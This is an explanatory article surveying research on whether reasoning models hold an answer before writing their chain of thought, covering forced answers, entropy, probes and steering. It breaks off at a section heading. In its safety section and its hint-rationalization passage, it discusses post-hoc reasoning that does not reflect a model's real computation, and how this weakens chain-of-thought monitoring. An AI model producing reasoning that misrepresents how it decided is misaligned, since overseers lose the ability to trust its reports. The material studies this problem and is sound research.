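# Do reasoning models favour an answer before they start reasoning? The evidence and how early confidence is measured

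## What it means to favour an answer before reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B are well-known early examples. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. It can run to thousands of tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process.

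Experiments since 2025 suggest that reasoning models often favour an answer before they start reasoning. At step zero, when the model has read the question but has not yet written any reasoning, researchers can frequently recover an answer, or at least a leaning towards one. *Think or Not?* (2025), an early report of the effect, found that the leaning was stronger on questions the model went on to get right.

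In this work, a model favours an answer if researchers can measure a leaning towards it at step zero, before reasoning starts. This definition doesn't assume that the model feels sure of anything. What the leaning implies about the reasoning that follows is harder to establish, and depends a good deal on how the researchers measured it.

### From the question to the first word

A language model first processes its entire input, including the question, in parallel, computing the internal states of all the tokens together. This phase is called prefill, as *APT-LLM* (2025) describes. The model then writes one token at a time, with each new token depending on everything before it. According to *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026), it stores vectors from every layer and every position of the prompt. Each later token uses these vectors, so the model does not have to recompute the question at each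 step.

The internal states, or hidden states, are lists of numbers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) arranges them in a grid with one column for each token and one row for each of the model's layers. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, and each cell of its grid holds 2,560 numbers. For a question of 100 tokens, the model therefore computes about 8.7 million of these numbers before it writes anything.

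The model uses the last layer's state at the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. In a reasoning model, this token usually begins the chain of thought and may be as uninformative as "Okay". *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes each step of written reasoning as a collapse, in which the model turns a hidden state into a single token, writes it out and reads it back as ordinary text. Most of the information in the state is lost. But the question's stored vectors remain available, so the model can use both them and the reasoning text when it finally produces the answer. An answer already present in those vectors could in principle influence the final answer without appearing in the reasoning text.

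A cell in the grid cannot depend on tokens to its right, so any answer found in the question's cells was there before the model started reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues told Gemma that the Sydney Opera House is in a country, asked for that country's capital and added an instruction to think step by step. They then used two lenses, which are readouts that show which word the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. At the question mark, *Canberra* ranked first from layer 25 with one lens and layer 27 with the other, well before the model had written the word *Australia*.

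Current models can answer quite hard questions without writing any reasoning, so they can compute those answers from the question alone. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (CoT is short for chain of thought) reports a test from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to give its final answer as the first token of its reply. The model got 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The earlier GPT-5.5 had reached 64% and 39% without written reasoning. These scores show that a model can have the answer before it starts reasoning. Checking whether the same model has it when it is about to reason at length requires an ordinary run.

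### Forced answers and entropy

The most direct way to check whether a model favours an answer before reasoning is to make it answer early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a chain of thought after a given sentence, append the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, and let the model finish, which produces a forced answer. Doing this before the first sentence and after each one gives a series A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer the model gives with no reasoning.

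For a multiple-choice question one can record more than the winning letter, because the model assigns a probability to every option. Answer entropy measures how evenly it spreads that probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over the options, with the probabilities rescaled if necessary to add up to 1, and the result is in bits. *Think or Not?* computes entropy in essentially this way after each reasoning step, starting from step zero.

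Take a question with four options. If the model gives each of them 0.25, every option contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and H is 2 bits, the most that four options allow. If it gives one option 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each, the large probability contributes about 0.20 and each small one about 0.22, so H is about 0.85 bits. (That this equals the largest probability is a coincidence.)

Entropy does not depend on which option is correct, so H stays the same if the 0.85 moves from the right option to a wrong one. Low entropy shows that the model has concentrated its probability on few options, which may or may not be the right ones. A separate measure, confidence in the correct option, is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and computing it requires the answer key.

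| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Entropy (bits) | Confidence in the correct option, if A is right | Confidence in the correct option, if C is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.92 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A system in everyday use can compute entropy on a question that nobody has answered yet, and could use it to decide when to stop reasoning. It cannot compute confidence in the correct option without knowing the correct answer, so that measure is a research tool. Entropy values need care when compared across datasets, because the maximum is log₂ n for n options, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and 3.32 bits for a question with ten options. A value of 0.9 bits therefore means near-complete indecision on a yes-or-no question but a strong leaning on a ten-option one.

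Whether low entropy is a good sign that an answer is correct depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 85% of the questions where it gives its favoured option a probability of 0.85.

### Probes, AUC and steering

Unlike a forced answer, which adds words that push the model into answering, a probe doesn't interfere with the run. It is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from the model's hidden states. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use one of the simplest kinds. They take the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning and average them separately for questions the model later answered "yes" and questions it later answered "no". Subtracting the "no" average from the "yes" average gives a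 direction, and a new question scores high if its hidden state points the same way.

Researchers often grade such a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Given a random question the model answered "yes" and another it answered "no", a probe with an AUC of 0.9 would rank the pair correctly about 90% of the time. That doesn't mean it would classify 90% of individual questions correctly. When the target is the model's own final answer, as with Cox and colleagues, the AUC also doesn't measure whether that answer is correct.

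In steering, researchers use a direction to change the model's hidden states instead of reading them. They add a multiple of the direction while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. Almost any large change to the hidden states can disrupt a model, so careful researchers also add a random direction of the same length and check whether the chosen direction has a larger effect.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

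The idea that a model chooses its answer before reasoning can combine four claims: that an answer can be read out early, that the model is confident early, that the early preference influences the final answer, and that the written reasoning is unnecessary. These claims need different experiments, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Even if a model's early preference matches its final answer on most questions, that doesn't establish all four.

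To show that an answer is readable, researchers need a forced answer or a probe that matches the final answer on new questions more often than guessing would. They also need a control. Zahedi and colleagues searched the hidden states for both the right answer and a plausible wrong one, such as Madrid and Lisbon. A lens that found both equally often would only be detecting the kind of word the question calls for.

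Researchers can read an answer from a model that has hardly any confidence in it. In the middle row of the table, option A is the most probable, but the entropy is almost as high as it would be if all the options were equally likely. Reporting only the most probable option is therefore not enough to establish early confidence, which depends on the whole distribution at step zero.

Showing that an early preference influences the final answer requires an intervention. The two may agree merely because both depend on the same knowledge, in which case removing the preference would change nothing. *MicroLens* demonstrates the difference between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses, on a question that involves no chain of thought. When the prompt calls for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a lens finds *Texas* in Gemma's hidden states in two places: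 at the token "Dallas" and, in higher layers, at the last token of the prompt. Zahedi and colleagues swapped the state for another one at the city token, across 40 pairs of such questions about US cities, and the model gave the new state's capital for 92% of them. The same swap at the last token worked for at most 8%. Only the edit, not the lens, could show which copy the model uses to find the capital. They made no such edit in the step-by-step runs, so their *Canberra* example shows only that the answer was readable.

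The claim that the reasoning is unnecessary is the strongest of the four. Testing it requires comparing results with and without the reasoning, and a high rate of agreement between A₀ and the final answer can't replace that comparison. Suppose the two agree on 80 of 100 questions, and on the other 20 the reasoning changed 15 answers from wrong to right and five from one wrong answer to another. The reasoning then raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though it left most answers unchanged.

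Reasoning improves accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Cox and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model that predates current reasoning models. On logical deduction, its accuracy rose from 65.4% without a chain of thought to 89.6% with one. On judging whether social behaviour is acceptable, its accuracy was 89.8% without a chain of thought and 88.6% with one. Reasoning therefore did not help on average in the second task, but it could still have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

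### Why it matters

Much of the interest in early preferences comes from AI safety, where people hope to use written reasoning as a record of how a model decided. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, it is common for one AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's chain of thought works far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

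The written reasoning is a good record only under certain conditions. Those listed in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) include that the model needs the text for complex reasoning, that people can read it, and that it reflects the computation the model actually performed. Post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer has settled internally, fails the last condition, and Cox and colleagues report evidence of it in several models. An early preference does not prove that the reasoning is post-hoc, because a model may start out favouring an answer, check it properly in writing and keep it. The text is then still a fair account of the check.

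The first condition is also becoming harder to meet. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a chain of thought. When a model can work out more without writing, its written reasoning doesn't have to contain as much.

Every token of reasoning takes time and computing power. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper by the interpretability company Goodfire and collaborators, stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as a probe was 95% confident of the final answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 33% on the harder GPQA Diamond, while the model kept more than 95% of its original accuracy on both. The stopping point varied from question to question. Skipping the reasoning altogether would mean relying on whatever the model has before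 it starts reasoning.

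## Forcing an answer before any reasoning

Some of the first evidence for an early preference came from research on wasted reasoning. In *Think or Not?*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, Xixian Yong and colleagues tried to measure how much each step of a chain of thought adds, so that a model could stop once further steps would add little. They forced the model to answer before the first step and again after every step.

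The experiments used two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The second is smaller than R1, and DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs. The results at step zero come from four sets of questions. MMLU-Pro contains hard exam questions from many academic subjects, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. MuSR contains questions about stories of around 1,000 words, for example about who committed a murder. ProntoQA consists of artificial logic puzzles, each with two possible answers.

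### How the readout works

Yong and colleagues force an answer in the usual way, by adding the marker that ends the reasoning and then an answer prompt. The prompt contains an instruction to put the final answer in a box, followed by "The correct answer is:" and the opening of the box, so whatever comes next should be the answer. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a letter, and the researchers read the probability of each letter without letting the model write anything. At step zero, before any reasoning, the end marker comes directly after the question.

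From these probabilities they compute H_i, the answer entropy after step i. A step's information gain is how much it lowers the entropy, H_{i−1} − H_i. A step that takes the entropy from 2 bits to 0.85 gains 1.15 bits. Over a chain of n steps, the gains add up to H₀ − H_n because the values in between cancel. If the entropy starts at 0.3 bits, the chain cannot gain more than 0.3 bits in total, however carefully the model checks its answer.

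A model can also gain information in this sense while becoming convinced of a wrong answer. Yong and colleagues therefore define a second, "targeted" gain for the correct answer c, which they print as

log [ P(c | Q, s₁ … s_{i−1}) / P(c | Q, s₁ … s_i) ]

Here Q is the question and s₁ … s_i are the first i steps. The fraction is upside down. When a step raises the model's confidence in c from 0.4 to 0.8, the fraction equals one half and its base-2 logarithm is −1, so a helpful step has a negative gain. Swapping the numerator and denominator gives +1 bit. This error does not affect the result at step zero, because the graphs plot the probability of the correct answer directly.

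Free-form answers take more work because they can span several tokens and there is no list of options. The researchers start inside the open box and follow the most probable next tokens, then the most probable tokens after each of those, until a closing bracket completes an answer. They multiply the probabilities along each path to get each answer's probability. If a model gives 0.6 to "1" as the first digit, 0.5 to "5" after it, and 0.9 to the closing bracket after "15", the answer 15 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The search goes at most ten tokens deep and keeps the five most probable answers.

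Calculating entropy from only five candidate answers can leave out most of the model's uncertainty. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A very uncertain model might give its five most likely answers a probability of 0.02 each and spread the remaining 0.9 over hundreds of others. The five entropy terms would then add up to only 0.56 bits, which would wrongly suggest confidence. Rescaling the five probabilities to add up to 1 gives 2.32 bits, the maximum for five answers, but a model that had narrowed the answer down to five equally likely options would get the same value. The finding about step zero avoids this problem because it comes from questions with a fixed list of answers.

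### The gap between right and wrong answers

QwQ-32B started with lower entropy and higher confidence in the correct option on questions it eventually answered correctly than on those it got wrong. Yong and colleagues found that this gap was clearest on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, which depend heavily on knowledge. They call the early preference an "intuitive prior" and report similar curves for the distilled DeepSeek model.

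Once reasoning began, entropy fell quickly on CommonsenseQA, while on MMLU-Pro and MuSR the curves for right and wrong answers separated smoothly. On ProntoQA, entropy rose before it fell. Yong and colleagues think this may be because the task has only two possible answers, and the first reasoning steps lead the model to consider the other one, which reduces its overconfidence. If they are right, some of the model's confidence at step zero was unfounded.

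The evidence for the gap is a set of plotted curves, with no numerical values given for step zero. Because chains differ in length, the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1, then fitted one curve to the right answers and another to the wrong ones. A fitted curve can draw on neighbouring points, so its left end may differ from the average reading at step zero.

Some of the curves also seem to be based on few questions. Every MMLU-Pro accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 1/350, which is what 70 questions with five runs each would produce. QwQ-32B's score of 76.29% would then mean 83 wrong answers, which could come from as few as 17 questions.

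Yong and colleagues mention "extensive prior exposure during training" as a possible cause, but they did not test it. Exposure could mean that the model had seen the test questions or only that it had learned the relevant facts, and distinguishing between the two requires a different kind of experiment.

The link between low entropy and correct answers also appears in models without special training for long reasoning. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, measured entropy as Llama and Gemma models of this kind gave their answers. It was consistently lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones, as it should be for any reasonably calibrated model.

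### Easy questions start ahead

The questions a model eventually gets right tend to be easier than those it gets wrong, so difficulty alone can produce a gap between the two groups at step zero.

A hypothetical model answers 200 questions, half easy and half hard. On the easy ones, it starts with a confidence of 0.8 in the correct option and is right 95% of the time after reasoning. On the hard ones, it starts at 0.3 and is right half the time after reasoning. In this example, the early preference has no influence on the final answer.

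| Final answer | Easy questions (early confidence 0.8) | Hard questions (early confidence 0.3) | Average early confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95 | 50 | 0.63 |
| Wrong | 5 | 50 | 0.35 |

Early confidence averages (95 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.3) / 145 = 0.63 for the right answers and (5 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.3) / 55 = 0.35 for the wrong ones. This large gap arises because most of the right answers come from easy questions and most of the wrong ones from hard questions. Within each kind of question, early confidence is identical for right and wrong answers.

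H₀, the reading at step zero, depends only on the question, so running a question five times produces five chains of thought but only one value of H₀. If the model gets the question right in three runs and wrong in two, the same value belongs in both groups. The gap that Yong and colleagues plotted must therefore come from differences between questions, not between correct and incorrect runs of the same question. Repeated runs can't show whether a stronger preference would have helped on a given question, so researchers have to change the preference to find out.

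Comparing only questions of equal difficulty would be a partial remedy, since a question may be easy for a model largely because the model can already answer it at step zero. Early preference and difficulty would then be nearly the same thing, so holding difficulty constant would remove most of the variation in early preference. Entropy at step zero can still indicate which questions the model is likely to get right, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning used the early preference.

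The result for confidence in the correct option is also less surprising than the result for entropy. If forced and final answers often agree, then when the final answer is right, the forced answer was usually right too, and confidence in the correct option was therefore already high. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is correct, so this agreement alone wouldn't link it to final accuracy.

A gap in early confidence between correct and incorrect solutions could come from the questions alone. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, took solutions that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had written for competition-style mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B then read each solution step by step while Guo recorded its entropy over the answer. In the kinds of problem with the highest accuracy, average entropy stayed lower for correct solutions than for incorrect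 ones. Before the first step, Qwen3-8B has read only the question, and its state cannot have influenced the model that wrote the solution, so any difference in entropy at that point must come from the questions.

Guo found no consistent difference between correct and incorrect solutions in confidence in the correct answer, and this confidence was often higher for incorrect solutions. This does not directly contradict the curves for QwQ-32B, because Guo used a different model as the reader and the answers were free-form. It suggests, however, that entropy and confidence in the correct option can behave differently. Guo's version of entropy also requires the answer key, because it measures the reader's uncertainty at each token as the reader is fed the true answer.

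### Allowing for the number of options

The maximum entropy for K options is log₂ K, so comparing tasks fairly requires dividing each entropy by its maximum. The result ranges from 0 to 1. An entropy of 0.9 bits becomes 0.90 with two options, 0.39 with five and 0.27 with ten. Without the division, models could seem more confident early on ProntoQA than on MMLU-Pro merely because entropy on ProntoQA cannot exceed 1 bit.

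The same problem can arise within one benchmark if the number of options varies. Suppose a model guesses at random, with every option equally likely, on equal numbers of four-option and ten-option questions. Its entropy is 2 bits on the four-option questions, where it gets 25% right, and 3.32 bits on the ten-option questions, where it gets 10% right. Its right answers then have an average entropy of 2.38 bits and its wrong answers 2.72, although every answer was a guess. Dividing each entropy by log₂ K, where K is the number of options, makes every value 1 and removes the gap. *Think or Not?* does not include this division in its entropy formula, and it reproduces an MMLU-Pro question that has nine options instead of the usual ten.

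Normalised entropy measures how far the model has narrowed down the options it was given, not its chance of being right. A model that splits its probability evenly between two of ten options has a normalised entropy of 0.30, while one that splits it evenly between the two options of a yes-or-no question has a normalised entropy of 1. In both cases the top option has a probability of one half, so that probability has to be read from the distribution itself.

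### Other ways to read an early answer

AI companies often withhold the access needed to read probabilities directly, so researchers usually sample many answers and count them instead. In *EAT*, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) did this throughout the reasoning, drawing 128 answers at each point. If an answer's true probability is 0.5, an estimate from 128 samples is typically off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 for eight samples.

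Sampling settings also affect the result. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at that temperature picks the first about 91% of the time. A model's sampled answers can therefore suggest more confidence than its probabilities do.

Their own method, Entropy After Think, appends the marker that ends the reasoning and computes the entropy of the next token over the model's whole vocabulary. This takes one pass through the model, whereas generating even one sampled answer took more than 50 times as long. Subtracting a later entropy from the entropy at step zero gives the information gained from the reasoning up to that point.

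The first token carries only part of the uncertainty about an answer. For an answer of two tokens, the total is

H(answer) = H(first token) + average H(second token, given the first)

If a model assigns 50% probability each to the answers 14 and 17, its first-token entropy can be zero because both begin with 1, even though there is a full bit of uncertainty about the answer. First-token entropy can also be high when the answer is certain, because the model's probability may be split between starting the reply with "The" and starting it with "So".

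An answer prompt reduces the second problem. Wang and colleagues had to add the words "The final answer:" for the entropy to track accuracy in two older distilled DeepSeek models. In two newer models, the entropy was useful without these words, though adding them still slightly improved the method's performance. High entropy in an older model without the prompt would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model had an early preference.

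Wang and colleagues could also use a small model to monitor a larger one. In one case, a 4-billion-parameter model read the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This can work once there is reasoning for both models to use. At step zero, before any reasoning, the small model has only the question, so its entropy reflects its own preference rather than the larger model's.

Methods calculate confidence in different ways. Some take the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities instead of their product, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. For the answer 15 in the earlier example, the product of the three probabilities is 0.27, but their geometric mean is 0.65.

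Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, compared several ways to decide at step zero whether a distilled DeepSeek model should reason at length or answer directly, including the entropy rule from *Think or Not?*. On GPQA Diamond, the 32-billion-parameter model chose to skip reasoning on only 0.5% of questions when asked outright whether reasoning was needed. A rule based on its stated confidence skipped reasoning on 31%, and the entropy rule on 90%. The rules have different thresholds, so the percentages do not measure a single quantity. Still, whether this model counts as ready to answer most GPQA questions at step zero depends almost entirely on the method.

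Entropy was useful in some of these tests. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the entropy rule skipped reasoning on 27% of GPQA questions, and accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 47.5% with reasoning on every question. Skipping reasoning on every question lowered accuracy to 19.2%, so the rule had evidently selected questions on which this model didn't need long reasoning. But Tan and colleagues found that methods of this kind were unstable across models and benchmarks.

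### Why "no-think" mode is a different test

Many reasoning models can run in a no-think mode, but their answers in that mode may not be the answers they favoured before any reasoning, because they can still reason in the reply. *Think or Not?* fills the space for reasoning with one sentence, which states that the question is simple and that the model will answer directly. The marker that ends the reasoning follows, and the model then writes its reply.

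QwQ-32B still reasoned at length in no-think mode. On the 2025 AIME, it wrote 13,291 tokens per problem and scored 68.00%, compared with 14,596 tokens and 70.67% in its normal mode. These scores are averages over five runs of the 30 problems, so the difference is four answers out of 150. Because the model reasoned before answering, the 68% does not measure its accuracy without reasoning. When researchers make reasoning models of this generation answer immediately, accuracy on the 2024 AIME is close to zero.

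The effect of no-think mode also depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. With the same sentence, the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote only 2,322 tokens per problem, and its accuracy fell from 56.67% to 22.67%. When Tan and colleagues tested the same model with a different no-think prompt, it wrote 13,933 tokens and scored 60.0%, compared with 11,155 tokens and 66.7% in its normal mode. Their AIME scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests they used 15 problems, so the difference in accuracy between the two modes may be a single problem.

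*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes two ways models resume reasoning after a no-think prompt. In "explicit thinking", the model reasons again, then adds a second end marker. In "implicit thinking", it reasons without adding one, so a program that looks only for markers would miss it.

Newer models do much the same. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used models and had another model, GPT-5.5, judge whether the text before each answer contained a step of inference. Restating the question or asserting an answer did not count. Five human annotators agreed with its judgements 98.8% of the time on average. With thinking switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out at least one step of inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across the models, inference before the answer was least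 common on yes-or-no questions and most common on open-ended ones. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in different formats, the models could more easily give only an answer if the question supplied candidate answers.

Lei and colleagues gave five models a stricter instruction to reply with only the answer on open-ended tasks. The share of responses that complied rose from almost none to only about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. At least some of the accuracy in ordinary no-think mode therefore seems to depend on reasoning in the reply.

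Yan, Liu and Wang (2026), in *EntroCut*, isolate this effect more directly in a smaller model. They cut off the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on the 2025 AIME. The model scored 38.1% when it could continue working in its reply, and 17.2% when it had to give its result immediately after the cut. The official reasoning ended early in both cases, so the difference came from what the model could write afterwards.

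A measurement at step zero requires text that breaks off where only an answer can follow. The readout with the open box does this, but a reasoning model has had little practice at answering with an empty space for reasoning. According to *SABER* (2025), switching off reasoning in a model that wasn't trained for it often causes a severe drop in performance, and adding even a modest share of no-think examples to the training data makes the drop considerably smaller. A wrong forced answer may therefore reflect the unfamiliar format as well as a lack of knowledge, so forced answers can understate what is available in the model at step zero. No-think scores can greatly overstate it.

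### Stopping once entropy is low

Yong and colleagues used their entropy measurements to create a rule for ending the reasoning, called Adaptive Think. After each paragraph of at least 120 characters, they force an answer and average −p log₂ p over the candidate answers, where p is each candidate's probability. The model stops reasoning and gives its final answer when this average falls below a chosen fraction of about 0.53 bits, the most any single candidate can contribute to the sum. With the fraction set at 0.1 and four options, the favourite needs a probability of about 0.975 for the reasoning to stop, if the other three are equally likely.

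On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B with Adaptive Think used 4,634 tokens per problem, about a third of its usual number, and scored 71.33% instead of 70.67%. In no-think mode, it had used almost three times as many tokens as with Adaptive Think. Averaged over six benchmarks, token use fell by 50.80% and accuracy rose by a relative 1.10%. Some of the accuracy gains are very small, such as one extra correct answer in 150 runs on the AIME, which suggests that overall accuracy held steady. The distilled DeepSeek model saved a similar share of tokens but lost some accuracy on MMLU-Pro and MuSR.

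Long reasoning can also lead a model away from a right answer. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the name of the study of reality in the broadest sense. In a full run, the model alternated between metaphysics and ontology before answering ontology, which is wrong according to the answer key. With Adaptive Think, it stopped sooner and answered metaphysics. Yong and colleagues selected this example because the model had failed in all five full runs and succeeded with early stopping, so it does not show how common such cases are.

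These savings come from the later part of the reasoning. Adaptive Think first checks the entropy after the model has written its first paragraph, so it never tests whether the model could have stopped at step zero. Loosening the threshold makes the model stop on weaker preferences, which lowered accuracy sharply on some tasks. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.96% to as low as 71.60% on ProntoQA and from 77.14% to 60.00% on MMLU-Pro. CommonsenseQA was much less sensitive. With the fraction raised to 0.3, the model averaged only 89 tokens per question and scored 85.81%, slightly above the 85.27% it reached with full reasoning. Although MMLU-Pro had one of the clearest gaps at step zero, the model still needed much of its reasoning to reach its usual accuracy on that benchmark.

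Wang and colleagues instead stop the reasoning once the entropy has stopped changing, whatever its level. Compared with giving every problem the same token limit, this saved 12% of tokens on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and 21% on the first half of the 2025 AIME, with no loss of accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, it saved nothing on the full set, and about 10% after they removed the questions that the model did not reliably solve in the end. On many of the removed questions, the entropy never settled, so the model reasoned until it reached its token limit. On others, the forced answer was right fairly often at the start but became less accurate as the reasoning went on, and the entropy did not clearly show the best point to stop.

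## Predicting and steering the answer from hidden states

Researchers can let a model reason as usual, then use a probe to check whether its hidden state at step zero predicted the final answer. Cox and colleagues published such an experiment in March 2026 and revised the paper in July. They also steered the models along the direction their probe had found, so their study provides evidence on both whether an answer is readable early and whether the early preference influences the final answer.

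### Five models and four yes-or-no tasks

The models were Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). All five are instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, but none is a reasoning model. They wrote a few sentences of reasoning because they were prompted to.

In Anachronisms, one of the four tasks, the model judges whether a sentence mixes historical periods, as when someone uses an iPhone during the battle of Iwo Jima. In Social Chemistry, it judges whether an action, such as keeping things clean, is appropriate. In Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence like "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. In Logical Deduction, it reads a description of the order of three objects and judges whether a statement about them is right.

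For each task, Cox and colleagues built the probe from 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. Every prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:", so step zero is the final colon. If μ is the average hidden state at that colon for each final answer, the probe's direction is

w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question with hidden state x then receives the score

s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

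This is the cosine of the angle between x and w. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no". The direction w would be (2, 0), a new state of (4, 3) would score 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.8, and a state of (0, 5) would score 0. The AUC depends only on how these scores rank the questions.

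The prompt offered "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order, and the researchers sorted the answers by meaning, not by letter. A probe that detected only a preference for the letter A would therefore have had an AUC close to 0.5.

### Where the probe succeeds

The probe was almost perfect on two tasks and much weaker on Logical Deduction. The last row of the table gives the five models' average change in accuracy when they reasoned before answering.

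| Model | Anachronisms | Social Chemistry | Sports Understanding | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |
| Change in accuracy with reasoning (points) | +1.2 | −0.2 | +9.4 | +9.7 |

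Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out their answers to Logical Deduction questions largely while reasoning, which would leave little for the probe to detect beforehand. The averages fit this only roughly, because reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding as on Logical Deduction, yet the probe's average AUC was 0.91 on Sports Understanding and 0.75 on Logical Deduction.

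Within Logical Deduction, the pattern is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. If a small model is mostly unsure with or without reasoning, its final answer may depend heavily on chance, because the researchers sampled the text at a temperature of 0.7. A reading at step zero can't predict how later random sampling will affect the answer. A low AUC can therefore mean that the model computes its answer during the reasoning, or that it never firmly settles on one.

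On Anachronisms, the probe predicted the model's own answers, including its mistakes. Gemma 2 2B answered only 77.2% of these questions correctly after reasoning, but the probe's AUC was 0.997. A perfect detector of real anachronisms would have predicted the model's answers with an AUC of only about 0.77, assuming the mistakes were spread evenly over "yes" and "no". The model's wrong answers were evidently already present in its hidden states at the colon.

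### What a high score can mean

A probe can learn a task itself instead of showing what the model has computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a control task to check for this in probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

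A simple linear probe got 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, the network's score was much weaker evidence about the language model, because the network could learn almost any labelling.

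Selectivity subtracts a probe's accuracy on a control task with random labels from its accuracy on the real task, but this does not isolate what the probe has memorised. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so it depends partly on the hidden states.

Memorisation is a smaller risk in the experiment by Cox and colleagues. Words recur between training and test data, but their questions do not, so a probe that had memorised random labels for 500 questions could not use them to label 500 new ones. The probe is also just a difference of two averages, so the only thing to tune is the layer. The researchers chose the layer with the highest AUC on the test questions, which slightly inflates the result. This could matter for an AUC of 0.69 but hardly matters for one of 0.99.

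It is harder to say what the direction represents. Cox and colleagues suggest that it captures a concept the task calls for, such as implausibility, rather than "my answer will be yes". The model would then reach its answer by applying that concept to the sentence. When the researchers converted the directions into words, "impossible" was among the top results for Anachronisms, though many of the words for the smallest Gemma model were meaningless fragments. On this reading, the hidden state at step zero already represents an iPhone at Iwo Jima as implausible. A person might notice the mismatch just as quickly and still go on to explain it.

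A probe can also detect an option that the model doesn't favour. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert had chosen A. In Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, their probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning on MMLU, which is unsurprising because the prompt contained the hint. At the end of the reasoning, probing still identified the hinted option with high accuracy, even where the model had rejected it. Predicting at the start of the reasoning whether a hint would change the model's answer was much harder, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.82 across three models, including Qwen3-8B.

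### Removing the reasoning or replacing it

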